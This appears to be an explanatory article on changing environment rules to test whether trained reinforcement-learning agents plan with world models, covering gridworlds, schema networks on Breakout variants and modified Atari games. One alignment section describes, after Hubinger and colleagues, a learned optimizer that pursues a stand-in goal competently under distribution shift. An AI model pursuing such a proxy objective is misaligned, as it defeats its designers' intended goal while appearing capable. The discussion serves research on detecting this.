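# Changing an environment's rules to test whether a trained agent plans with a world model

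## Changing an environment's rules while keeping its goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. Even if a trained agent reaches its goal almost every time, that doesn't show how it chooses its actions. It may predict where each action would lead and pick the best one, or it may have stored a good response for every situation that came up in training. To tell these apart, researchers keep the goal but change the environment's rules after training, for example by swapping the left and right controls, weakening gravity or moving a wall. They then watch what the agent does, though they disagree about what the results show.

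This kind of test predates AI research. In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats they counted, 19 took the shortcut, and Tolman concluded that rats carry a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. But when Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 13 published studies of the maze, including the original, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, they found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of the 47 experiments. When human participants took the shortcut, they were mostly steering by a visible cue. An artificial agent could likewise pass such a test for a reason the tester did not have in mind.

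### A small grid

The standard mathematical description of such an environment is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. $T$ is also called the "transition dynamics" and is sometimes written $P$.

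One example environment is a grid five squares wide and three high. The state is the agent's square, written as (column, row). The agent starts at (1,2), the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at (5,2), the right end. The actions are up, down, left and right, and each moves the agent one square unless the edge of the grid stops it. For example, $T((3,2) \mid (2,2), \text{right}) = 1$. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

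A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward that $R$ gives for the $k$-th move and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, four presses of "right" earn $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and no policy does better.

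Swapping the left and right controls leaves the goal in place and the best return at 0.729, but the agent must now press "left" four times to earn it. An agent that keeps pressing "right" pushes against the left edge forever and earns nothing. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, is therefore 0.729.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026), a study of robots and other controllers that keep learning after deployment, describes such a test in general terms. The states, actions, observations, scoring, starting positions and episode length stay the same. The only requirement on the dynamics is that the probabilities of the next states change for at least one action in at least one state. This condition is weak enough that altering one square satisfies it, as does changing what every button does.

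### Models, plans and habits

A world model is an internal representation that can be used to predict the consequences of actions. In the grid, it is whatever inside the agent produces (3,2) when given (2,2) and "right". The survey *World Models* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and adds that a model need not reproduce the world in full detail.

Not everyone asks for that much. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count a network as having a world model if a simple function can read the current state of the world off its internal activity, subject to checks against trivial cases. They leave the effects of actions to future work. An agent could satisfy their definition by keeping track of its own square while having no means of predicting what "right" would do. They also refuse to infer a model from accuracy: a program could predict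 every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in calling that a model of the game. (In a grid of 15 squares a table of transitions is a perfectly serviceable world model. The objection bites when the question is whether good performance will carry over to cases outside the table.)

Planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of alternatives at the time of choice. A planner at (1,2) calculates that going right reaches the goal in four moves and that starting with "up" takes six, so it goes right. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) break planning into conditions that an experimenter can check: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Planning takes a lot of computation,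 because even looking four steps ahead with four possible actions at each step gives 256 sequences.

A habit is a stored mapping from situations to actions that the agent uses without predicting consequences. For the grid, it could be a list of 14 entries, one for each square except the goal, beginning "at (1,2), press right". Many agents instead store a value for each action, such as 0.729 for "right" and 0.590 for "up", and take the action with the highest value. This still counts as a habit here, because the values don't specify where the actions lead. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes habitual control as computationally efficient but inflexible because it replaces computation with memory.

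The labels "model-free" and "model-based" describe how someone built the agent, so they don't settle whether it plans with a world model. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by what the agent does with experience. A model-free agent uses experience mainly to improve its value estimates, while a model-based agent learns an explicit model from it and then uses that model. Training may still produce something in a model-free network that works like a model, and Bush and colleagues set out to discover whether it does.

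A model-based agent can also be misclassified, because not all such agents consult the model when they choose an action. Some unroll it forward from the present state at each choice, while others use it only in the background. In Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, the agent practises on imagined experience between real moves. This practice improves a table of stored values, which the agent looks up when it acts. Researchers call this "background planning", but under the definition above it is a habit that the model helped to train. If experimenters correct the model but allow no further practice, the agent's behaviour will not change.

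An agent can have a world model without being able to update it or without planning with it, though people often conflate these three claims. A Dyna agent has a model and updates it, but chooses its actions from stored values. A planner with frozen weights may plan well with a model it cannot revise. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes an ideal model-based agent that revises its model with each observation and then reasons afresh about what to do.

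### What a tester can change

A tester can change an environment's rewards without changing its rules. For example, making the goal square subtract a point changes $R$ but not $T$. Psychologists do this with animals by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unpalatable. If the animal keeps pressing, even in a session where no food arrives, they call the pressing a habit.

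A change of appearance alters only the observations and leaves both functions unchanged. *AdaJEPA* (2026), a study of world models that adjust themselves during use, tests such changes, including blur, dim lighting and recoloured objects, separately from changes to the physics and to the maze.

The swapped controls are an example of a law change, which alters how actions or objects behave. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) uses a larger version, a 17 × 17 grid with obstacles, in which motion rules such as rotation change where a command sends the agent. Some tests combine familiar rules with new maps, and others pair rules that never occurred together in training.

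New maps are a layout change, which alters where things are but not the laws of how they behave. Even so, if a wall is placed on the middle square, (3,2), the probability of reaching it by pressing "right" at (2,2) falls from 1 to 0. Strictly by the definition, $T$ has changed, just as it did when the controls were swapped. The wall alters the result of four square-action pairs, the ones that used to lead into the blocked square, while the swap alters 28 of the 56, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

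It stops looking that way once the map enters the state. Let $x$ be the agent's square, $m$ the map of walls and edges, and $d(a)$ the displacement that action $a$ produces. Then a single rule covers every grid of this kind:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + d(a) & \text{if that square is free in } m,\\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Moving a wall changes $m$, while swapping the controls changes $d$. Kirk and colleagues model such cases as a "contextual" Markov decision process, in which a context, here the map, stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) splits the context into behavioural context, which covers the rules by which the environment responds, and physical context, which covers geometry and location. Its example is a grid in which "forward" moves the agent one cell if the cell ahead is free, whichever room the agent is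 in.

An agent should therefore cope with a new map if it has learned the rule, but not if it has memorised the old map. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) bases its layout tests on this reasoning. The reasoning holds only if a learned model stores the rule in a form that applies to other maps, and Mesbah and Wu found that this often fails. They trained two model-based methods, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room, froze them, and measured how well their models predicted the next step elsewhere. In one condition, they changed only the room's position, shifting it by 26 or 39 cells. Prediction error still rose when the agent observed its position as global coordinates, but the predictions held up far better when it observed its distances to the nearest obstacles. Both methods had an explicit world model, so failure under a new layout is weak evidence that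 an agent lacks one.

Results for one kind of change do not transfer to the others. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, ran three standard learning algorithms on grids while altering one component at a time, and the algorithms ranked differently depending on which component changed. There is also less evidence about changes to the dynamics than about changes to the starting state. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in their survey, 42 varied the starting state, which includes how objects are arranged, and 19 varied the dynamics, but only one of those 19 varied nothing else.

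### What the agent may learn, remember and see

In a frozen test, the agent's weights stay fixed after the change. The score is zero-shot if the agent has had no further training in the changed environment. A network with memory can still adapt under both conditions, because it can carry information from one step to the next without changing its weights. Kirk and colleagues expressly allow this within an episode.

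In the grid, a frozen agent needs memory to recover if the tester swaps the controls without any sign of the change. Every competent agent first presses "right" and stays where it is. This failure could be due to reversed controls, an invisible wall or a dead button. An agent with memory can try "left" next, find that it moves right, and reach the goal on the fifth press, for a return of 0.656 and a regret of only 0.073. A frozen agent without memory is still in the same state, so it keeps pressing "right" forever, whether it follows a list of habits or plans with an outdated model.

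Other tests let the agent's weights keep learning. AdaJEPA, for example, adjusts parts of its network each time it replans. Recovery in these tests is evidence about the agent and its learning procedure together, and unless the design prevents it, the recovery could come from a new habit as easily as from a revised model. The setting in *JEPA-TTT* partly prevents this by hiding the score from the agent during the test. Reward therefore cannot reinforce new habits, and anything the agent learns has to come from observing the effects of its actions.

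The test result also depends on what the agent knows about the change. A tester can make the change visible (a wall in plain view), announce it (by instruction or through an extra input), or hide it. Dolan and Dayan write that a model-based chooser adapts immediately to altered transitions, but they mean one that has received information about the change. If the agent hasn't, an immediate failure is little evidence of whether it plans with a world model. Psychologists have found a similar problem when testing people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if the experimenter fails to make the outcome properly undesirable, goal-directed actions are mistaken for habits.

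### Reaching an outcome and searching for it

The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because a system can reliably reach an outcome without searching for it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an "optimizer" as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The 14-entry list isn't an optimizer either, though it takes the agent to the goal from every square on the grid. Someone who saw only the agent's moves on that grid couldn't tell the list from a planner.

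If the middle square is visibly blocked, an agent following the list walks into the wall, while a planner that takes in the new map goes round in six moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that how a network generalises depends on whether it learned to act by heuristics or by planning. Their paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studies a network that solves box-pushing puzzles.

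Better generalisation can be harmful if an agent has learned the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Put it among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and it may navigate expertly to the red objects. It has kept its navigation skill, but its objective was never the intended one. An agent running on habits would be more likely to wander ineffectively, which people would notice. Changing the rules while keeping the goal can provide evidence about whether an agent searches, but finding out what it searches for takes a different test, in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a stand-in lead to different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that nobody has established whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

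Researchers interpret changed-rule tests in three ways. Some hold that failure shows the agent was relying on habit, as when an agent that excels at the video game Breakout fails on slight variants of it. Others hold that an agent that adapts to new consequences must have a model of them. A third group, including Bush and colleagues, holds that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent plans, because other mechanisms can produce the same moves, so researchers have to look inside the network.

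## The case that failure exposes a memorised policy: schema networks and Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against rows of bricks at the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns a point. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a model-free agent on their own version of the game and then changed the layout, for example by raising the paddle a few pixels or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent scored so poorly that they concluded it had never learned how its actions control the paddle, or how the paddle controls the ball.

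They argue that a player who knows how the paddle, ball, bricks and walls interact can work out what will happen in any arrangement of them, even one it never practised on. By planning with that knowledge, the player could in theory play every variation perfectly. If an agent plays the original game well but fails when the objects are rearranged, it probably wasn't planning this way. More likely, it learned a policy that ties certain screens to certain actions, and the new screens don't match the ones it learned.

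The design rules out two explanations for failure. The change is in plain view, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by trial and error, and the rules stay the same, so an outdated model can't be the cause. To pass, an agent has to plan with a model but never has to update it. Vicarious, the AI company where the researchers worked, put the conclusion more bluntly in *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), writing that the behaviours people take for intelligence in such agents are "simply stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues".

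The argument also requires an agent that has a world model and copes with the variations, since otherwise the variations might just be too hard. Kansky and colleagues built such an agent, called a schema network.

### Entities and schemas

A schema network takes as input a list of entities, which a separate vision system has to supply. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object is a separate entity. Each entity has the same 53 binary attributes recording what it is a part of: 21 for the parts of a brick, 30 for the parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. Further binary variables encode position. The input doesn't indicate which attributes matter, so the network has to learn, for example, that the ball bounces the same way off every part of a brick.

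A schema is a small rule that predicts one attribute, or a reward, at the next time step. It is a logical AND over a few present attributes and, optionally, an action. A simplified schema for a ball hitting a brick would be

$$\phi^{\text{hit}} = \text{AND}\big(\text{ball at }(x,y),\ \text{ball moving up},\ \text{brick at }(x,y+1)\big).$$

If all three conditions hold, the schema is active and predicts a reward of 1. Other schemas with the same conditions predict that the brick will vanish and that the ball will move down. If there is no brick at $(x,y+1)$, the schema is inactive and predicts nothing. (A still picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this in their own version by letting schemas refer to two successive frames.)

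A ball also turns downwards when it hits the top wall, and a separate schema covers this case. The network combines all the schemas that predict the same attribute with a logical OR, so the ball will move down if it has hit a brick or the top wall. Keeping the causes separate helps with planning, because the agent can start from an event it wants and look up the different ways to bring it about.

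The rule $\phi^{\text{hit}}$ doesn't specify coordinates. The network learns it as a template, called an "ungrounded" schema, then fills in the coordinates to make a copy for every position and time step. The same rule therefore applies to a brick in a new place as to a brick in an old one. This property also let a single rule cover every map in the small grid, and here the designers built it into the architecture.

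Most things on the screen don't move from one frame to the next, and the network shouldn't need a schema for each of them. A "self-transition" takes care of this. For entity $i$ and position $j$, let $s_{i,j}$ be 1 if the entity is there now, and let $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ be the schemas that would move it away. Then

$$\Lambda_{i,j} = \text{AND}(\neg\phi^1, \dots, \neg\phi^k, s_{i,j}),$$

so the entity stays where it is unless some schema predicts a move. The prediction for each position attribute is the OR of $\Lambda_{i,j}$ and all the schemas that predict that attribute. Multiplying these predictions over all entities and attributes gives the transition function $T$ for the whole screen.

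### Learning the rules from play

The network learns schemas from recorded play. Each row $x_n$ of a binary table lists the attributes of one entity and its near neighbours at one moment, and $y_n$ records whether the event of interest, such as a reward, followed. A candidate schema is a binary column $w$ whose ones mark the conditions it requires. The product $(1-x_n)w$ counts the required conditions missing from row $n$, and the schema is active when this count is zero.

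Suppose there are five possible conditions: ball here, ball moving up, brick above, brick is red, and wall to the left. The schema for hitting a brick, $w = (1,1,1,0,0)$, requires only the first three. In the row $(1,1,1,0,1)$, the brick is another colour and there is a wall to the left, but all three required conditions hold, so the schema predicts a reward. In $(1,1,0,0,1)$, there is no brick above, so the count of missing conditions is 1 and the schema does not predict a reward.

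Finding the set of schemas with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity is an NP-hard problem, which in practice rules out an exact solution for a game of this size. Kansky and colleagues instead add schemas one at a time. The procedure picks an event that no existing schema predicts and solves

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{n:\,y_n=1}(1-x_n)w$$

under two constraints: the new schema must predict the chosen event, and it must give no false alarms. To make this fast, they let the entries of $w$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns it into a linear program, and the answer usually comes out as ones and zeros anyway. A schema that insisted on red bricks would raise the sum whenever a brick of another colour gave a reward. One that left out "brick above" would give a false alarm every time the ball rose through empty space. A second linear program strips out any condition that does no work, and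 the procedure moves on to the next unexplained event.

This only works if the same situation always leads to the same outcome. The researchers removed contradictory cases from the data beforehand, and they list random environments among the problems they had not yet solved.

### Planning backwards from a reward

To choose its actions, the agent copies the network across a fixed number of future time steps, so that schemas link the actions at each step to later attributes and rewards. It then runs max-product belief propagation, an algorithm in which neighbouring variables exchange messages about which of their values are still possible. One forward pass gives a rough list of the rewards the agent might reach, but this list can be too optimistic. For example, if an object could move to A or to B, the pass may list a reward that requires it to be in both places.

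The agent picks the earliest reward on the list, sets it to 1 and works backwards. Suppose the reward comes at step 12. The ball must then be under a brick and moving up at step 11, so it must have bounced off the paddle at step 6. For the paddle to be there, the agent must choose "left" at steps 4 and 5. If two requirements need different actions at the same step, a depth-first search looks for another route, and if there isn't one, the agent tries the next reward on the list. With the chosen reward fixed, it rules out as many penalties as it can, such as the one for dropping the ball. It carries out the actions and plans again.

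A schema network holds an explicit model and plans with it when it chooses an action. It has no learned policy, so there is no dispute about how it makes its decisions.

### The variations and the scores

The comparison agent used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a leading model-free algorithm of the time, in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and train one shared network. Kansky and colleagues trained it on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and the schema network on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout, a smaller version. They then tested both on four variations without further training.

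Offset Paddle raises the paddle by a few pixels. Middle Wall puts a wall in the middle of the screen that the agent has to aim around. In Random Target, hitting any brick destroys the whole group, which reappears at a random position, so the agent has to aim again each time. Juggling has no bricks and three balls, launched so that a perfect player could keep all of them in the air. The best possible score in Juggling is zero, according to Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*.

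A fifth variation, Half Negative Bricks, had its own training game, in which bricks of six colours added a point and bricks of two colours subtracted one, with the negative bricks scattered at random. For the test, the researchers put all the positive bricks on one half of the screen and all the negative ones on the other. An agent that had learned which colours add points should aim for the positive half.

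| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
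| Half Negative Bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The schema network wins by a wide margin on the first four variations. It almost never drops a ball in Juggling, and it scores higher with the raised paddle than on the standard game, perhaps because the ball travels a shorter distance and episodes have a time limit.

Half Negative Bricks is much weaker evidence. The schema network leads the better A3C agent by 4.22 points, which is less than the spread of either agent's scores. In the draft of *Schema Networks* (2017) submitted for review, the image-only A3C agent scored 5.95 and the schema network 6.34, which is practically a tie. Entity information lowered A3C's score in the draft but raised it in the published paper. The image-only score changed by almost ten points between the two versions, although both describe the same amount of A3C training, which suggests that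 the results depended heavily on the particular training runs.

Kansky and colleagues also compared a schema network with a Progressive Network, an extension of A3C designed for transfer. For each new task, a Progressive Network freezes its existing networks and adds a new one, with connections that let it reuse their features. Both systems trained on 100,000 frames of standard Breakout, then 45,000 frames of Middle Wall. The schema network played Middle Wall well from the first frame and learned nothing further, since it already had every rule it needed. The Progressive Network took a long time to learn the new game. This wasn't a frozen test, because the Progressive Network could change its weights, but it showed that reusing learned visual features is a poor substitute for reusing rules.

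### What A3C's low scores can show

The argument has the form "if the agent had a model, it would succeed; it failed; so it has no model". But a model alone doesn't guarantee success. Let $M$ stand for holding a model that applies to the new arrangement, $P$ for planning with it, $V$ for recognising the objects in the changed picture, $H$ for looking far enough ahead, and $S$ for playing well. What Kansky and colleagues can claim is

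$$(M \wedge P \wedge V \wedge H) \Rightarrow S, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \neg S \Rightarrow (\neg M \vee \neg P \vee \neg V \vee \neg H).$$

If an agent fails, at least one of the four is missing. We can attribute the failure to the model or the planning only if we know that the agent could still interpret the image. The schema network had a vision system to do this for it, while A3C had to interpret the image itself.

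Nobody can calculate how far A3C's score fell from standard Breakout, because Vicarious says the agent reached expert scores on the original game but gives no figure. The table omits that score because A3C trained on standard Breakout, and the researchers describe its zero-shot score there as unknown. The company did publish a baseline for Space Invaders, where the results were mixed. When the protective bunkers sat 3% higher, A3C's score fell 22%, from 44.2 to 34.5, which is hard to call a collapse when random play scored −9.19. With only one alien on the screen, A3C did no better than random play (6.94 against 7.45).

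A3C was also trained for only 200,000 frames, which is very little for this kind of algorithm. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) used 43 million frames to bring an A3C agent to a score of 302 on Atari's Breakout, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Vicarious's game was simpler. Vicarious's published scores also average only the best two of A3C's five training runs, but all five of the schema network's. Selecting the best runs favours A3C, which makes its low scores more striking, but two runs are weak evidence for a claim about model-free agents in general.

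A larger problem is that the schema network differs from A3C in more than having a model and a planner. Its templates also refer only to relative positions, so once it has learned how the ball bounces off the paddle, the rule applies at any paddle height. A3C trained with the paddle at a single height, so nothing in its training discouraged a policy that depends on that height. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the schema network's advantage comes from planning and how much from the templates.

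Kansky and colleagues have a fair reply to part of this. They also gave one set of A3C agents the entity information, in 34 extra image channels that marked the shapes on the screen and each part of the paddle. They left out details that don't matter for the game, which could only help the agents. These agents did better with the raised paddle and in Juggling, but still did far worse than the schema network. So having to find the objects in raw pixels wasn't A3C's only problem. But the extra channels don't supply the assumption that a rule learned in one place holds everywhere else, and a wall in the middle of the screen is an unfamiliar input whether it is shown as colour or as a label.

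The conclusion also applies only to layout changes, since Kansky and colleagues say that the variations all share the same dynamics. The drifting and falling balls in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) and *JAXtari* (2026) do change the dynamics. Random Target looks like an exception, because hitting one brick now moves the whole group. A schema network would predict that wrongly, but it plans again from whatever it sees next, so the mistake does little harm. The team did build a variation with moving obstacles, and they reported in the *Schema Networks* draft that it "required additional training to adapt to the new dynamics". The published paper doesn't mention this variation. The schema network might have looked like an agent without a model if judged by its zero-shot score there.

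### Later experiments with Breakout agents

Early follow-up work showed that changing only a game's appearance can make an agent fail. In 2018, Gamrian and Goldberg changed only the look of Breakout, for instance by drawing diagonal lines in the background or adding a brick-sized rectangle that had no effect on the ball. Their A3C agent's score fell from 302 to between 0 and 3. They then trained a second network to translate each altered frame back into the original game's style, without changing the agent's policy, and the agent scored between 300 and 362.

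So a collapse to zero can leave the policy intact. The recovery doesn't show that the agent had a model, since the translation only returned it to the game it had trained on. But the recovery does make the Middle Wall result harder to interpret. If a harmless rectangle can ruin an A3C agent, a solid wall might do so by its appearance alone, before the agent needs to aim around it. A version of Middle Wall in which the ball passes through the wall would have separated the effect of the wall's appearance from the effect of having to aim around it, but Kansky and colleagues didn't report one.

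The training algorithm also affects which changes an agent can handle. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Breakout agents with each of four model-free algorithms and measured how strongly each part of the screen influenced their networks. Bricks accounted for about 60% of the influence in DQN and QR-DQN, which learn values for actions from a store of past experience, and about 20% in A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents performed as well as before. Changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks didn't hurt any of the agents' performance. Since all four algorithms are model-free, the presence or absence of an explicit model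 can't explain these differences.

Older experiments with better-trained agents support a narrower version of the charge that they memorise a policy. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested an agent trained with PPO for 50 million steps. They launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of them new to the agent, and it generally coped. It scored nothing when the ball flew horizontally, but no player could have reached the ball in that case. They then tested "tunnelling", the strategy of clearing a column of bricks so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many more. For each brick on the board, they removed the rest of its column, so that one good shot would open a tunnel. The agent didn't take the opportunity and kept sending the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged.

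Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found something similar in an A2C agent. A tunnel in one position strongly influenced the agent's network, but the effect weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right. If the agent had been looking for tunnels, their position should have made little difference. Together, these experiments suggest that the agents had learned to return the ball fairly generally but had not learned to aim. This is close to what Kansky and colleagues inferred, and the evidence for it, where the ball went and what affected the network, is better than a low score.

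Returning the ball doesn't require a world model. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) describes a program, learned from a single demonstration, that matched an expert Breakout player for 500 steps using features such as whether the paddle was to the left or right of the ball. Such a rule predicts nothing, yet it should work just as well with the paddle a few pixels higher. Offset Paddle therefore seems to test how narrow a policy is. Middle Wall and Random Target are better tests of planning because the agent has to aim the ball.

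Agents that undoubtedly plan with a model can also fail. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' version of the schema network transferred to a game with two balls without further training and kept roughly the same average score. But on the ordinary game it sometimes left bricks standing. Once it had broken through to the top wall, the next reward could lie beyond its planning horizon $H$, leaving it nothing to plan for. The model was good enough and the planner was running, but $H$ was too short.

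More recent work challenges $M$, particularly the idea that a learned model carries over to a new arrangement. Mesbah and Wu examined one of their model-based agents and found that its representations of matching situations could become less similar after a change of room. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares several systems that all plan with world models learned from images. One that divided the scene cleanly into objects held up better under unfamiliar conditions than one that learned to represent the scene as a whole. A third, which didn't divide the scene into objects but used similar pretrained visual features, did about as well as the first. Since all of these systems plan with a model, something else must explain the differences in robustness, and the visual features seem to be an important part of it.

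The most direct present-day support for Kansky and colleagues comes from robots. *World Action Planner* (2026) tests whether simulated robot arms can pick up objects that are no longer where they were in training. The policy π0.5 mostly grasped at the wrong objects near the target's old position, and it never succeeded when the target had moved far away. Another policy, Cosmos Policy, failed every task and kept closing its gripper where the target used to be. Cosmos Policy was developed from a network trained to generate video, so it may well contain some knowledge of how scenes unfold. If so, it didn't use that knowledge to find the object.

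## The same case with modified Atari games and human players

To show that their Breakout variations were not simply too hard, Kansky and colleagues needed a second agent, the schema network, that played them well. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt did without one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by changing Atari games in ways that should make them easier for people. If people then score higher and a trained agent's score still drops sharply, added difficulty can't be the cause.

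Earlier tests tended to make Atari games harder. The original cartridges have switches for game mode and difficulty, and in 2018 Jesse Farebrother and two colleagues used them to test agents trained with DQN on versions the agents had never played. People usually score lower on a harder version too, so an agent's lower score is little evidence of how it plays.

Simplifying a game rules out only this explanation for A3C's low scores in Breakout. The agent could still be scoring low for other reasons, such as failing to recognise what is on the screen.

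### An opponent that stands still

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the difference in points runs from −21 to 21. The computer plays the left paddle by following the ball up and down. An agent that plays the right paddle can therefore tell roughly how high the ball is from the position of the left paddle.

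The agent could learn to move towards the height of the ball or towards the height of the opponent's paddle. As long as the two heights are about equal, both rules produce the same moves and score the same points, so training doesn't favour following the ball. But suppose the opponent freezes after each return. On a court 100 units high, it hits the ball at height 30 and stays there while the ball travels to height 70. An agent that follows the ball ends up at 70 and returns it, while one that follows the opponent waits at 30 and misses by 40 units.

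Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, tested PPO-trained agents against this "lazy" opponent, and the average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Earlier work had found that agents could not catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. As a control, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the lazy version from the start, and these scored 18.1. That version is therefore no harder for the algorithm either, and the drop comes from what the agents learned from ordinary Pong.

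Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice, would not have exposed the shortcut. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agent understood the game. The maps show that the opponent affects the network's choice, but not what the network uses it for.

This is convincing evidence of a shortcut but weaker evidence about planning, because an agent could pass the test by following the ball out of habit. A planner could also fail if it had learned its model from ordinary Pong and that model estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

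### Editing a game through its memory

Researchers usually run the original Atari programs in an emulator and have no source code to change, but they can read and overwrite the console's working memory. HackAtari modifies games this way. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move, and writing the same number into each makes the cars travel in line.

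Pong takes more care to modify because two cells, 21 and 50, hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Only edits to cell 21 work, since the game recalculates cell 50 at every step. To make the opponent lazy, HackAtari compares the ball's current position with its position one step earlier to determine which way it is moving. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari puts the opponent's paddle back where it last hit the ball.

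The first release contained 50 variations of 16 games. Some change the rewards, for instance by discouraging shooting. These variations alter the goal, so they belong to a different kind of test.

### Which changes the agents survived

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 10 million frames of each original game, then tested them on nine variations without further training. They also had people practise on the original games and play both versions, with at least three players behind each average. Scores in different games aren't comparable as they stand, so in 2025 they introduced a measure called performance change:

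$$\text{PC} = \frac{L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{|L_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here $L$ is the agent's score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game. A performance change of 0 means the agent kept its lead over random play, and −1 means it lost all of it. In lazy Pong, random play scores −20.1. If it scores about the same in ordinary Pong, the agent's lead shrinks from 36.1 points to 7.5, and the performance change is −28.6/36.1, or −0.79. All the values in the table are calculated on the assumption that random play scores about the same in both versions of a game.

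| Game and change | Kind of change | PPO, original → changed | Performance change | PPO trained on the changed game | People, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars black | appearance | 31.4 → 24.6 | −0.22 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | layout | 2312 → 456 | −0.85 | 2228 | 4592 → 6149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | layout | 724 → 496 | −0.37 | 1181 | 640 → 726 |
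| Frostbite, ice stands still | law | 313 → 265 | −0.19 | 991 | 4916 → 29360 |
| Freeway, cars in line | law | 31.4 → 20.4 | −0.35 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | law | 16.0 → −12.6 | −0.79 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm only | law | 90.9 → 1.9 | −0.88 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | law | 1838 → 0 | −1 | 0 | 2344 → 12200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | law | 3480 → 0 | −1 | 0 | 7320 → 50000 |

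(Taking away the barrels or the monkeys counts as a law change here because the game stops producing them. The shields in Space Invaders are part of the starting arrangement.)

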